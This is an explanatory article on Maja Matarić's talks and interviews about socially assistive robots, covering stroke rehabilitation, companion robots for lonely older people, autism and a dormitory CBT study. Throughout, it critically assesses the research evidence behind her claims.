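# Maja Matarić's talks and interviews on robots that care for people

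## Who is Maja Matarić, and what does she mean by a robot that cares?

Maja Matarić is a computer scientist and roboticist at the University of Southern California (USC). She helped found socially assistive robotics, a field that builds robots to help people through talk, gesture and encouragement instead of physical work. She moved from Belgrade to the United States at 16 and completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994 under the roboticist Rodney Brooks. For about the first ten years of her career, she studied teams of robots that flocked, foraged and divided up tasks among themselves. In 2005 she and her doctoral student David Feil-Seifer published the paper that defined socially assistive robotics. She has explained the field to general audiences ever since, in magazine profiles, lectures, TEDx talks and podcasts.

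### From robot teams to stroke patients

Matarić explains her change of subject with a story about her children. On "Ever Wonder?", the California Science Center's podcast, she recalled that after her first child was born, she had to explain why she built robots as well as what she did all day. The flocking robots were fun, new and difficult, and she does not regret them, but she wanted an answer that anybody would recognize as helping someone. In another version, told to Leah Hoffmann in the Communications of the ACM interview *Personalizing Interactions*, she had two small children and wanted work whose effect even a child could grasp. The change was slower than the story suggests. Matarić's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a paper on robot teams as late as 2009, four years after the one with Feil-Seifer.

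Matarić says openly that she had the tools before she had the problem. As a roboticist, she looked for something that imperfect robots could do for people within a few years. A household servant like those in films, able to unload the car and make lunch, was too hard. She found people recovering from surgery or a stroke who had to exercise for hours a day, could not have anyone else do it for them, and had nobody with them to keep them going. A skeptic could call this a solution in search of a problem, and she partly concedes the risk. She said on the same podcast that engineers tend to build most of the machine before they check it with anyone, and that her lab tries to avoid this by talking to users from the first day.

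### The 2005 definition

*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) places the field where two already named categories of robot overlap. Assistive robots give aid or support to a human user, and at the time nearly all of them did so through physical contact. Examples included powered wheelchairs, manipulator arms and machines that move a patient's limb. Socially interactive robots have interaction as their main task. A socially assistive robot is meant to help people, like the first category, but does so through speech, gesture and other social behavior, like the second.

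A socially interactive robot seeks close and effective interaction for its own sake, while a socially assistive robot seeks it in order to achieve "measurable progress" in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. The paper warns that a robot may appeal to its user without helping their rehabilitation, or help without appealing to them. Measurable progress is a demanding standard, and a useful one for judging the claims that came later.

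Descriptions of her talks are looser than the definition. The text accompanying her first TEDx talk, *TEDxUSC - Maja Mataric* (2010), and the summary of a 2017 lecture by the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, describe the robots as coaches, motivators and companions. A companion robot is meant mainly to keep somebody company, which sounds like interaction for its own sake. But when Matarić used the word "companion" herself in *Maja Matarić's work with socially assistive robotics earns her the Athena Lecturer Award* (Wessling, 2024), she tied it to people with specific needs in health, education, learning or rehabilitation, which fits the definition. On "Ever Wonder?" she also presented the isolation of old people as a problem that a robot could relieve. If company is the treatment for loneliness, a companion robot fits the definition as long as somebody measures whether the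 person becomes less lonely.

### What the robot does

Stroke exercise is the clearest example, partly because an effective therapy that involved no touching already existed. A stroke often leaves one arm weak, and hard practice with that arm in the following months can restore a good deal of movement. In constraint-induced therapy, the patient wears a mitt on the good arm for fourteen waking hours a day, and for up to six of those hours uses the weak arm for everyday tasks such as turning newspaper pages or moving pencils from one bin to another. A therapist watches, encourages and suggests better movements without moving the arm, but therapists' time is scarce.

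*Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation* (2007) describes a robot that Matarić, Eriksson and colleagues built to supply some of that attention. Its wheeled base followed the patient around the room, using a laser scanner to find the patient's legs. A motion sensor, strapped to the patient's weak arm like a wristwatch, sent readings to the robot by radio. The software used the angle of the arm to work out whether the patient was reaching for something. If the arm had been still for a while, the robot gave a gentle reminder; if it had been active, the robot gave praise. A camera on top could turn toward the patient or shake like a head. The robot also logged the movements for the therapist. It never touched the patient, which removed most of the safety worry of having a motor pull on an injured arm.

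The team tried it with six people for about an hour each. (The paper is inconsistent about whether all six had had a stroke.) The participants either shelved magazines or moved the arm in any way they liked, and the robot behaved in one of three ways:

- beeps and other sound effects only;
- a synthesized voice that prompted once and then let the matter drop;
- a recorded human voice that kept on prompting.

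Participants kept to the exercises much better with the robot than without it, and they all preferred the recorded voice to the synthesized one. These results are encouraging but limited. Patients in the comparison condition received no prompts, so any reminder might have worked as well as the robot. The recorded voice was also the persistent one, so the study could not show which of those two features improved compliance. One patient found that lifting the arm without a magazine would fool the sensor, and enjoyed doing it. Matarić still mentions such cheating among the things that surprised her early on.

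In that pilot the robot adjusted to the arm and little else, and the researchers chose its manner in advance. Matarić later described on "Ever Wonder?" how she could make a robot extroverted or introverted by changing how fast it talked, how high its voice was, how much it moved its arms and how close it came. A programmer can set all of these because they are measurable. She uses "personalization" to mean fitting these settings, and the advice that goes with them, to one person over time. Until recently the dialogue was the least flexible part, because programmers wrote every line beforehand. She told Wessling that large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation, had replaced those scripts within about two years.

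In 2005, Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked why one would use a robot that never touches people when a handheld computer could issue the same reminders, but they left the question unanswered. Matarić now answers that people engage more and do better when the robot is physically in the room with them, and cites, among other things, a study of students in dormitories.

### What "care" means

A nurse can care for a patient without caring about the patient, and most of the confusion over "robots that care" comes from mixing up the two. Matarić uses "care" in the first sense, to mean behavior that supports a person, such as noticing that the person's arm has stopped moving, saying something encouraging, and staying patient for the sixth hour. The parentheses in the title of her lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), "Creating Robots That (Provide) Care", reflect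 this meaning.

She does not claim that the robots feel anything, and describes emotion as something observers attribute to them. The lecture's abstract, in AAAS's *Socially Assistive Robotics* (2017), says that people "readily ascribe intention, personality and emotion to robots", and the 2005 paper described a human tendency to attribute goals to even the simplest thing that moves. Speaking to Communications of the ACM, she used the verb "agentify" for the same habit. Her wording is not always so careful. The title of a 2020 paper from her group, listed in her CV, describes robots "using empathy" to reduce children's pain and distress while staff insert an intravenous line. Given the rest of her work, "empathy" there most likely means a way of talking to a frightened child.

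Matarić's own explanation of why social support works raises a difficulty, though. She said on "Ever Wonder?" that people are motivated by knowing that someone else is paying attention and cares. The stroke robot meets the first condition in a limited way, because its sensor registers whether the arm moves, but it does not care. Her case therefore depends on people responding to signs of concern that the robot does not feel, and continuing to respond once they know this.

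### Automation and augmentation

Matarić also often contrasts robots that do a person's work, which she calls automation, with robots that help the person do it, which she calls augmentation. She treats the two as ends of a spectrum. She says robotics began at the automation end, with "dirty, dull, and dangerous" jobs, and most of it still aims to make some process faster and cheaper, often by taking the human out. Her example is the factory robot working behind a cage. She puts a robot that encourages someone with depression, or someone relearning the use of a limb, at the augmentation end.

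Matarić's household example is the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner. She owns one and has nothing against it, but a person who cannot face the day needs the will to get out of bed more than a clean floor. Whether the person or the Roomba then does the vacuuming hardly matters to her. A socially assistive robot is supposed to help the person want to get up.

She made the same point to Communications of the ACM. She said people struggle to take medicine and do stroke exercises because both remind them that they are ill, not because they forget the medicine or can't work out how to do the exercises. The exercises are also boring, repetitive and often stigmatizing. If she is right, a machine that only issues reminders addresses the wrong problem, which is a fair criticism of much of what her own 2007 robot did.

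The contrast between augmenting people and automating their work is persuasive for stroke patients, whose recovery can't be automated because the arm improves only if they move it. It is less persuasive for therapists. In constraint-induced therapy, the therapist's job is to watch and encourage the patient for six hours, and a robot that takes over part of that job automates it, even while augmenting the patient. Matarić and colleagues wrote in 2007 that they meant to add to existing therapists, not replace them. Her usual answer is that there is a care gap, with no therapist available for most of those hours.

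### The main appearances

Matarić's core message has changed little since 2010, but the problems it addresses have shifted. The TEDxUSC talk presented the robots as a possible answer to a growing health care problem. By 2017 the future of work was also a theme. Nash's (2018) episode notes for *Socially Assistive Robots with Maja Matarić* mention the care gap, and the abstract of *The Pransky interview* (Pransky, 2019) refers to supplementing parents, carers, clinicians and teachers. Conversational AI and mental health become more prominent later, in the notes to Possible's *Socially assistive robots with Maja Matarić* (2023), JAMA Medical News' *Socially Assistive Robots, Part 2* (2025) and ACM ByteCast's *Maja Matarić* (2025). Class Central, a course catalog, summarizes the second TEDx talk, and a notice in USC Viterbi's *The USC Professor Who Pioneered Socially Assistive Robotics* (2026)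 covers the most recent profile. Producers and catalogers write such notes, so they indicate her topics but are a poor source for her exact claims.

| Date | Appearance | Audience | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov 2009 | The New Yorker, feature by Jerome Groopman | General readers | Headline: "Robots That Care" |
| 13 Apr 2010 | TEDxUSC | General public | Robots that never touch the user can coach, motivate and keep company |
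| 17 Feb 2017 | AAAS lecture, Boston | Scientists of all fields | Therapy and care through social interaction; augmentation |
| 25 May 2017 | BCS lecture, London | Computing professionals | Robots should give people the drive to do their own work |
| 19 Mar 2018 | Robohub podcast | Robotics enthusiasts | Episode notes: the care gap, and openings for new companies |
| June 2019 | Pransky interview | Robotics industry | Abstract: sustained, personalized support that supplements carers |
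| 28 Oct 2020 | "Ever Wonder?" | Museum public | Augmentation over automation; robots need personalities |
| 28 June 2023 | Possible podcast | Technology listeners | Episode notes: a personal "buddy" for everyone |
| 12 Feb 2024 | TEDxPaloAlto | General public | Class Central summary: robots that adapt to one user over time |
| 2024 | Communications of the ACM | Computing professionals | Personalization is why the robots work; they should connect people |
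| 2 July 2025 | JAMA Medical News podcast | Clinicians | Episode notes: AI is advancing the field, from autism to depression |
| 20 Aug 2025 | ACM ByteCast | Computing professionals | Episode notes: why progress is slow; privacy, bias and dehumanization |
| Apr 2026 | Press profile (publication not named) | Not stated | USC Viterbi notice: her career, and robots for mental health |

Matarić's CV dates the "Possible" episode to March 2023, but a podcast directory gives the June date.

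### Her positions and interests

Matarić has taught at USC since 1997. She holds a named chair there and is a distinguished professor of computer science, neuroscience and pediatrics. From July 2022 she also spent one day a week at Google Brain, an AI research group, and in August 2023 she went on sabbatical from USC to become a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. ACM ByteCast still gave both her USC and DeepMind titles in August 2025. In 2016 she co-founded Embodied, a maker of companion robots for children that has since closed, and was its chief science officer until November 2018. Its chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, had been her postdoctoral researcher in 1999.

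These ties are relevant to two of the appearances. When she discussed business opportunities in the field on Robohub in March 2018, she was an officer of Embodied, which was pursuing one. She was working for Google, which builds language models, when she told Wessling in 2024 that such models had given social robots an "incredible, enabling, fundamental capability". The definition and the stroke pilot predate her connection to Embodied by about a decade and her connection to Google by at least fifteen years.

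## Why does she say people need such robots?

Matarić argues that people are more likely to do something hard for their health, such as exercising a weak arm, if someone encourages them. Many have nobody to encourage them for enough hours of the day. She concludes that a socially assistive robot can provide some of the missing encouragement.

Chaffee (2017), in *A future with robots as companions could be closer than you think*, quotes Matarić telling that year's AAAS meeting that the social component is "the only thing that reliably makes people change behavior". That is an exaggeration, since prices and laws change behavior too, but her argument requires only that encouragement helps. In Next Avenue's *How Social Robots Could Help Older Patients Help Themselves*, she cites conversations with many stroke therapists to support her point that stroke patients lack motivation, not instructions.

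Matarić described one of her lab's tests to Armitage (2019), in *Countdown to Big Data in Precision Health*. The lab put robots in older people's homes to monitor how long they sat in their favorite chair. If someone sat too long, the robot encouraged them to walk around, and when they got up it did a little dance. People followed its instructions well for several weeks, but the change in behavior ended when the lab took the robot away. She gave no numbers and mentioned no comparison group. If the result holds, the robot's presence caused the change, which supports her claim that people need such robots. But the robot might have to stay for good, and she didn't say how long would be enough.

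### The care gap

The second step, that people go without support because there are too few carers, appears in her talks from early on. The description of *TEDxUSC2010.9.15---Maja Mataric* proposes one-on-one attention from robots as part of the answer to the "growing healthcare problem" of its title, though it does not define the problem. An attendee at Matarić's talk *Socially Assistive Robotics and Discoveries on the Research Path* was more explicit, writing in undated notes, under the heading "Bridging the Care Gap", that there are not enough people to care for the young, the ill and the old. In Hirshon's radio item *Social Robots* (2017), Matarić said she wanted machines to help people "when they don't have human help and care". She described a personalized robot to Chaffee as a "force multiplier for human care".

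The pandemic made her case more urgent. On "Ever Wonder?" in October 2020, she said it had exposed existing needs, which then "got blown up". Autistic children could not safely get some of their usual services, most schooling had moved into the home, and nursing homes could not keep their residents safe. She expected socially assistive robots to start coming out in the next two or three years, though she added that she is always an optimist. The abstract of her lecture *Robots That Care* (2023) still cited needs that the pandemic had "both caused and exposed". But in 2024 she told Communications of the ACM that the consumer market had no robots affordable, safe and accessible enough for the purpose.

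She seldom puts a number on the gap. Next to her remarks, Wessling's article adds its own figures, that 400,000 nursing-home and assisted-living staff had quit since January 2020 and that 10,000 people were turning 65 every day. Neither figure measures the gap, because the first leaves out anyone hired in the meantime and most people do not need care when they turn 65. A more recent ABC News report, *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), supports the general picture. It attributes a deepening shortage of home care aides in the United States to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads.

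Different groups of people lack different things. Matarić said on "Ever Wonder?" that older people have often outlived their friends, and that their children and grandchildren have lives of their own. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) estimate in *Wired for companionship* that over a quarter of older adults worldwide are lonely.

Autistic children need to practise being with other people, but because they find this hard, others often avoid or shun them. Matarić's robot is meant to give a child an undemanding partner to practise with, so that the child is better prepared to play with other children. In 2020 she said that about one in 45 to 65 American children had an autism diagnosis and that the number was still rising. She said families could get services if they could afford them and knew where to look. She also applies the argument to anxiety, which she called "huge" and "pervasive", and her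 lab has since tried robot-delivered therapy with students in dormitories.

### Would robots replace carers?

In 2017, Matarić told Medrano in *Futuristic Robot Helpers Can Influence Human Behavior* that robots will never be like people and that this "should never be the goal".

Matarić gave her fullest answer on "Ever Wonder?", drawing partly on her family's experience of Alzheimer's disease. Someone with Alzheimer's may need help at any hour, have psychotic episodes or become violent. Somebody has to get them out of bed, take them to the toilet, change their sheets and paint their nails. Matarić said machines can do none of these things, because nobody can yet be confident that a machine is safe around people so frail.

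She then said that nursing-home carers tell her the work is so hard, and watching residents lose themselves so heartbreaking, that people leave as quickly as they can, and only those with a sense of mission do it at all. Such a carer most enjoys painting the nails of a resident, whom Matarić calls Becky. Becky becomes calm, seems to smile, and is happy. But the carer can't paint Becky's nails because she has to change all the beds. Matarić concluded that we need robots to do the beds so that people can paint the nails.

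The robot in this story is not the kind Matarić builds, because changing a bed is physical work. She told Communications of the ACM that robots still can't handle the physical world effectively, and that she doesn't need hers to handle people. A socially assistive robot would keep Becky company and perhaps keep her calm. That is closer to the nail painting, the part of the job the carer wants to do herself. Matarić doesn't resolve this tension. One could answer that the robot would sit with Becky only while the carer was busy elsewhere, which seems a sensible use of it, though the carer would still have to change the beds.

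In the same answer she said that people should be taking care of people, and that society has to change its entire structure so that care work is "valued and trained and paid". She thought there would be room for machines even then, because people need so much support. Four years later she told Wessling that if humans were "properly trained and properly rewarded" for looking after others, "we would not need robots to do it". These statements conflict, because in the first, robots permanently supplement good human care, and in the second they substitute for care that society has chosen not to pay for. Some of her other reasons fit the first statement better, since they would still apply if carers were paid more. Medrano notes, for example, that people feel less embarrassed in front of a machine than in front of a carer, and less guilty about asking it for help.

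Neither version deals with cost. Matarić told Wessling that she has never claimed in her work that robots will be better than humans, but a robot that is no better than a carer can still replace one if it is cheaper and good enough for whoever is paying. In *What Robots Can—and Can't—Do for the Old and Lonely*, Engelhart (2021) reports critics' fear that robots will be used to ration care, with human company treated as an indulgence. Companies' assurances don't settle whether robots will replace carers. Khachikyan, who is developing a hospital and nursing-home robot called Robin, told Fortune (2025) that the aim is to fill gaps in the workforce, not to replace health workers, but he also said that Robin "will take more and more responsibilities".

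### Do companion robots make older people less lonely?

The third step, that a robot can supply some of the missing support, is easiest to test with loneliness. Matarić said in 2020 that much the same things make people less lonely in every culture: someone asks how they are feeling, listens and offers emotional support. Researchers have given companion robots to older people, with mixed results.

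Murayama and Takase (2025) ran one of the better trials of people living at home, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited 73 people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely, and randomly assigned them to spend four weeks with or without a small talking robot, BOCCO emo. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and nearly all were women. On a loneliness scale that runs from 20 to 80, the average score fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful because an earlier trial of Paro, a robotic seal, had found one that large. The benefit was therefore probably real, but less than half the size they had hoped for.

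A bigger problem with using this trial to support Matarić is that people wrote most of the robot's side of the conversation. When a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, a trained operator wrote a sympathetic reply, which the robot read out. Operators worked in shifts so that somebody could answer at any hour, and relatives could send messages too. Only the reminders, quizzes and similar activities were automatic. The control group received no service at all, so the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of human attention, and a nightly phone call might have worked as well. The service also needed staff around the clock, and the care gap makes such staff scarce.

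Loneliness is also different from isolation, though Matarić tends to mention them together. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), by two Cardiff University researchers in The Conversation, describes loneliness as the feeling that one's relationships are insufficient, which people can have even with others around them. Participants in the Tokyo trial felt less lonely, but how often they saw or spoke to friends and relatives did not change significantly.

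Reviews that pool several studies disagree, mainly because they count different things as robots and accept different kinds of study. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants, counting voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as social robots. They found that loneliness fell by about 0.59 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. Only eight of the studies had control groups, but the effect was larger in those. People in institutions benefited more than people in their own homes. The effects were also stronger in Japan and Turkey than in the United States, which is some evidence against Matarić's view that the remedy works similarly across cultures.

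The result that fits Matarić's account of loneliness least well comes from *Digital bridges to social connection*, a 2025 meta-analysis. It covers only four robot studies, all with an untreated comparison group, and their combined effect on loneliness was not statistically significant. The two studies of robotic pets showed a large benefit (effect size −1.17), while the two studies of conversational robots showed almost none (−0.08). Her account implies that a robot that asks people how they feel should do better than a robotic pet. Two studies of each kind are far too few to settle this, though, and one of the conversational studies involved younger people with mental health problems.

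Later reviews are slightly more favorable to talking robots. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, suggests that physical robots may reduce loneliness somewhat more than conversational software, but the comparison was exploratory. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, from September 2026, describes a two-month study of 60 older people who lived alone. Half of them had an AI care robot, and their loneliness, isolation and depression improved compared with the other half. The review also describes a study of Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot, in which the improvements were not statistically significant.

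Together, these studies make it likely that a companion robot relieves loneliness for some older people, at least for a month or two. The evidence is strongest for robotic pets in care homes and weaker for what Matarić has in mind, a robot that holds its own conversations with someone living at home.

### What older people use in 2026

According to Engelhart, by May 2021 aging departments in 21 American states had given out more than 20,000 robot cats and dogs, which cost about a hundred dollars each. New York had first tried them with sixty people, 70% of whom felt less lonely a year later. In Britain, West Berkshire Council has been testing robotic pets in its care homes.

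The best-known talking companion is ElliQ, a tabletop robot that looks a bit like a lamp. It starts conversations, suggests activities and reminds people about medicines and appointments. By October 2026 it was in thousands of American homes, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026). Its maker, Intuition Robotics, reports that 95% of participants in its program felt less lonely. Like New York's 70%, this is weak evidence without a comparison group, because some people become less lonely anyway and others may want to please whoever gave them the robot. UTMB is now recruiting people aged 65 and over to use ElliQ at home for about eight weeks, to learn how they use it and what doesn't fit into their day.

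In 2023 Matarić told Lopez, in *These family robots can play trivia and act as security*, that the robots then on sale could have some limited value for people cut off from human contact. Otherwise, she did not find them particularly useful, partly because they were not personalized enough to meet individual needs.

A robot in Durham, New Hampshire, comes closer to her idea. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him and could not find enough home care workers. Several times a day, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 rolls into their living room and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it shows a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. The robot is part of a federally funded University of New Hampshire pilot run by computer scientist Momotaz Begum's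 lab. Begum told the Associated Press that tabletop companions like ElliQ can't do enough for her purposes. She wants to reduce the burden on carers, and she said a carer "does way more than social companionship".

Most of that additional work is physical, and robots do very little of it. The Cardiff researchers write that current systems can't wash or dress someone or help them up after a fall, and are best at monitoring and prompting. Robin's developers plan for it to eventually help older patients change their clothes and use the toilet. ABC News reports that humanoid robots are still far from useful in most homes, and that one could injure a person with limited mobility if the robot tripped.

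## Do people respond to a robot's company, and does it help them?

Matarić's robots do none of that physical work, so they are useful only if people respond to their company. "It's actually not that hard to get people to trust machines," she told Wessling of The Robot Report in 2024, adding that this could be dangerous. Her next question is whether a machine that people trust can help with their health, well-being or education.

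### Why a body and not a screen

Matarić starts her explanation with people's habit of ascribing intentions and feelings to machines. Chatbots can trigger the same habit, so it is not by itself a reason to build a robot. She also claims that people respond more strongly to something physically present. On the California Science Center podcast, she said that more of our brain is engaged around other physical creatures, whether people, pets or robots, and that we learn better and are more motivated around them. In the interview with Armitage for Stanford Medicine (2019), she said that encouragement works best when it comes from a physical agent, such as a person, pet or robot.

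She named no study for the claim about the brain. The claims about learning and motivation are easier to test. Researchers can give one group a robot and another group the same program on a screen.

Her lab applied the idea in Kiwi, a robot it built for autistic children. Kiwi is a green bird that sits on a tabletop. A puppeteer helped design its fabric body, but the robot operates on its own. The lab avoided a human shape to make Kiwi less intimidating than a person, but gave its face simple human features because children use it to practise reading expressions, following someone's gaze and taking turns.

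The robot's face is a screen. Matarić explained on the podcast that mechanical eyebrows and a mechanical mouth need a lot of motors, which make a robot expensive, heavy and possibly dangerous. A mechanical face that is slightly wrong also looks creepy, an effect known as the uncanny valley. A face on a screen is easy to change, so if a child finds the eyes off-putting, the lab can make them smaller. The lab left off wings because children would have enjoyed playing with them and been distracted, and because it didn't want children to learn to grab the arms of people they hardly know.

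A screen displays the gaze and expressions that the child is meant to learn from, and the robot's body is there to make the child respond to them. Matarić claims that a screen with a body around it works better than a screen alone.

The right design also depends on the user. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) describes how her lab showed Blossom, a small tabletop robot with a crocheted cover, to 15 anxious students and 15 therapists. Touching was a distraction with Kiwi, but people wanted to pet and hold Blossom, so the lab programmed it to lean toward the side they petted. Some people liked livelier movement and others found it distracting, so the lab added a control for how much Blossom moves.

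### Matching the robot's personality to the user's

Matarić told the podcast about a study in which people met one robot that behaved like an extrovert and another that behaved like an introvert. Participants took several tests, so they didn't know that the personality test was the one that mattered. Introverts said they liked the robots equally, but they spent longer with the introverted one. She concluded that people's behavior reveals preferences they aren't always conscious of.

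The most likely source for this story is Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić (2008), *User—robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy*. Their robot coached stroke patients without touching them, in a style that ranged from nurturing to challenging depending on how extroverted the user was. In later experiments, the robot adjusted its style as it went along.

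A National Science Foundation grant appears to have paid for this work. According to the grant's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, people exercised longer with a robot whose personality matched their own, as Matarić says. But they also reported enjoying the matched robot more, which contradicts part of her account. She may have had a different experiment in mind.

According to the summary, the longer sessions may have had more to do with the coaching style than with how shy the robot seemed. The extroverted robot challenged people to exercise harder, while the introverted one offered more praise and less challenge.

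Other research gives only modest support for matching a robot's personality to the user's. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) usually labels the matching studies it lists "Similarity", but it labels a 2008 study by Tapus and Matarić "Complementary/Different", the opposite of what Matarić described. *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020) covers very few studies of human and robot personality together. One found that a close match improved performance. Another found that a sociable robot did less well with conscientious people, which a designer who matched only on extroversion would miss.

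### The dormitory study

Some of Matarić's evidence that a robot's physical presence helps people comes from a study in student dormitories. She told Communications of the ACM that her lab had delivered the same LLM-based therapy through a chatbot and through a robot. Students used both, she said, but only those with the robot "measurably reduced their psychiatric distress".

*LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024) reports the study in full, including a third group that she didn't mention. The researchers recruited 42 students, excluding anyone whose screening score indicated moderately severe or severe depression, and 38 finished. For 15 days the students did exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a talking therapy in which people practise changing unhelpful thoughts and behavior. Therapists often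 set such exercises as homework, and many patients don't do them. In one exercise, the students looked for evidence against a distorted thought. In the other, they worked out what triggers a problem and how to cope with it.

Fourteen students did the exercises with Blossom, twelve with a chatbot and twelve on standard CBT worksheets. Blossom and the chatbot both used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and students in all three groups typed their answers. Blossom spoke its replies while tilting its head from side to side. While it waited, it slowly raised and lowered its head as if breathing. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the other seven.

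The students rated their general distress on the 45-item Outcome Questionnaire on days 1, 8 and 15, with higher scores meaning more distress. They also rated their anxiety before and after each session.

| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Average distress on day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Fall in distress by day 15 (95% interval) | 8.8 (0.4 to 17.5) | about 1.7 (−11.3 to 14.6) | 17.8 (8.4 to 29.1) |
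| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average days of use in the optional week | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

(The chatbot's 1.7 is the midpoint of its interval.)

Matarić's statement is accurate about the robot and the chatbot. Distress fell significantly in the robot group and not in the chatbot group. But it fell about twice as much in the worksheet group as in the robot group. The results therefore support the worksheet over the robot at least as well as they support the robot over the chatbot.

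Neither conclusion follows, because Kian and colleagues tested the change in distress within each group but never tested whether it differed between groups. Suppose, for example, that distress falls by 4 points in a robot group, with an interval of 1 to 7, and by 2 points in a chatbot group, with an interval of −1 to 5. Only the robot group's fall is statistically significant, because only its interval excludes zero. That doesn't show that the robot worked better, because the difference between the two falls hasn't been tested.

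But that conclusion depends on the difference between the falls, which is 2 points. This difference is less certain than either fall because the errors in both contribute to it. Each average fall has a margin of 3 points either way, so for separate groups the margin on the difference is roughly the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2. The interval for the difference therefore runs from about −2 to 6, and the chatbot could easily have been the better of the two.

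The same rough calculation on the real figures puts the robot about 7 points ahead of the chatbot, with an interval from about −8 to 23. The worksheets were 9 points ahead of the robot, with an interval from about −4 to 22. Groups of a dozen or so students are too small to settle either comparison.

There are other reasons for caution. Kian and colleagues do not say that they assigned students to groups at random, and the robot group started about 14 points more distressed than the chatbot group. That gap was not statistically significant, but in groups this small even a large gap often isn't. People with high distress scores tend to score lower the next time regardless of treatment, which may account for some of the robot group's improvement. The robot also spoke, while the chatbot only displayed text. Kian and colleagues acknowledge that even a real advantage might have come from the robot's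 voice rather than its body.

For anxiety, the researchers did compare the groups. Anxiety fell significantly on more days in the robot group, but those students had also started out more anxious, perhaps because the robot itself made them nervous. A statistical model that adjusted for anxiety before the session estimated that students ended 6.3 points lower with the robot, and 6.7 points lower with the chatbot, than with worksheets. The robot's body therefore made no visible difference on this measure. In the optional week, chatbot users did the exercises on more days than robot users, though the differences in use could be due to chance.

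The interviews fit Matarić's account better. One student said of the chatbot, "There is nobody there." Others felt it didn't care about what they told it. Students with Blossom were much less critical of the LLM, though it was the same one the chatbot used. One of them compared the robot to a friend or a pet. Some said seeing it on their desk reminded them to do the exercises. Another thought something so cute lacked a therapist's authority.

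The strongest evidence for the robot comes from what students typed. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) analyzed transcripts from apparently the same students, 14 who used a robot and 12 who used a chatbot. Four trained undergraduates judged whether each message showed active engagement and whether it disclosed intimate opinions, judgments or emotions. Between the first day and the last, the share of messages with intimate disclosures rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. The share showing active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot.

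This time the researchers did compare the changes between groups, and both differences were significant. So the students probably opened up more to a talking robot than to a silent chatbot. Opening up tends to go with better results in therapy, but these students' distress scores don't show whether it helped them.

### How clear is the evidence?

In the same 2024 interview, Matarić said there was "very clear evidence" that physical embodiment is fundamental to improving engagement and outcomes, and that screen agents compare "largely unfavorably". She has a reasonable case on engagement. Kian and colleagues cite experiments in which people complied more readily with a robot in the room than with the same robot on video. This is a fairer test than the dormitory study because both conditions use the same robot. The grant summary on Grantome reports that robots were more effective and better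 accepted than computers offering the same type of rehabilitation exercises.

According to Kian and colleagues, a 2019 review by Deng, Mutlu and Matarić concluded that robots outperform virtual agents in a broad range of settings, particularly where the task depends on a relationship. Matarić co-wrote the review, so it isn't an independent check on her claim.

Researchers outside her lab have been more cautious. Chief Healthcare Executive reported on a review, led by Nicole Robinson of Queensland University of Technology, of 27 trials in which social robots delivered psychological and social support. The results were largely promising, but the trials were small and had shortcomings in randomization, blind assessment and follow-up. Chief Healthcare Executive called the results "murky" in its headline. Robinson's team asked whether robots help, not whether they help more than screens do. On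 the second question, the January 2026 meta-analysis of loneliness found only a tentative advantage for robots over software. "Very clear" is therefore too strong a description of the evidence on outcomes, even if it is nearly right for engagement.

In about 2017, an older participant in one of Matarić's studies raised a more practical objection. The participant said the robot was cute, but asked why it couldn't do "as many things as my iPad can". Matarić told the story to show how differently people react to robots, and what their reactions might reveal about stereotypes and cognitive biases. The question was also sensible, because being cute isn't enough reason to use a robot if the same exercises would work as well on an iPad the person already has.

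### Does the effect last?

People might also respond to a robot because it is new. The transcripts offer some evidence against this, since engagement with Blossom rose over two weeks. Kian and colleagues also cite a longer study in which users rated their conversations with a robot more highly even as the novelty wore off. But once the exercises became optional, students with the robot did them on only two days out of seven, partly because final exams were close and partly because they were tired of having only two exercises to choose from.

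Two weeks is short for CBT, which often takes six to ten weeks or longer. The US National Institute of Mental Health is now funding a six-week trial in which Matarić's lab puts robots in anxious students' homes. NIH's *Personalized AI-Driven Models for Supporting User Engagement and Adherence in Health Interventions* (2024) describes the original plan, for 120 students in two groups of 60. Half of each group would have a personalized robot and half an unpersonalized one. The personalized robots would adapt to what they could see and hear of the student in one group, and to what the student asked for in the other.

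The lab has since changed the design. The trial's registration, the University of Southern California's *Personalized AI-Driven Models in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety*, lists 140 students randomly assigned to three groups, one for each kind of personalization and one with an unpersonalized robot. The trial started on 30 March 2026 and was still recruiting in May. The university expects to complete it in August 2028, so the main results are probably some way off.

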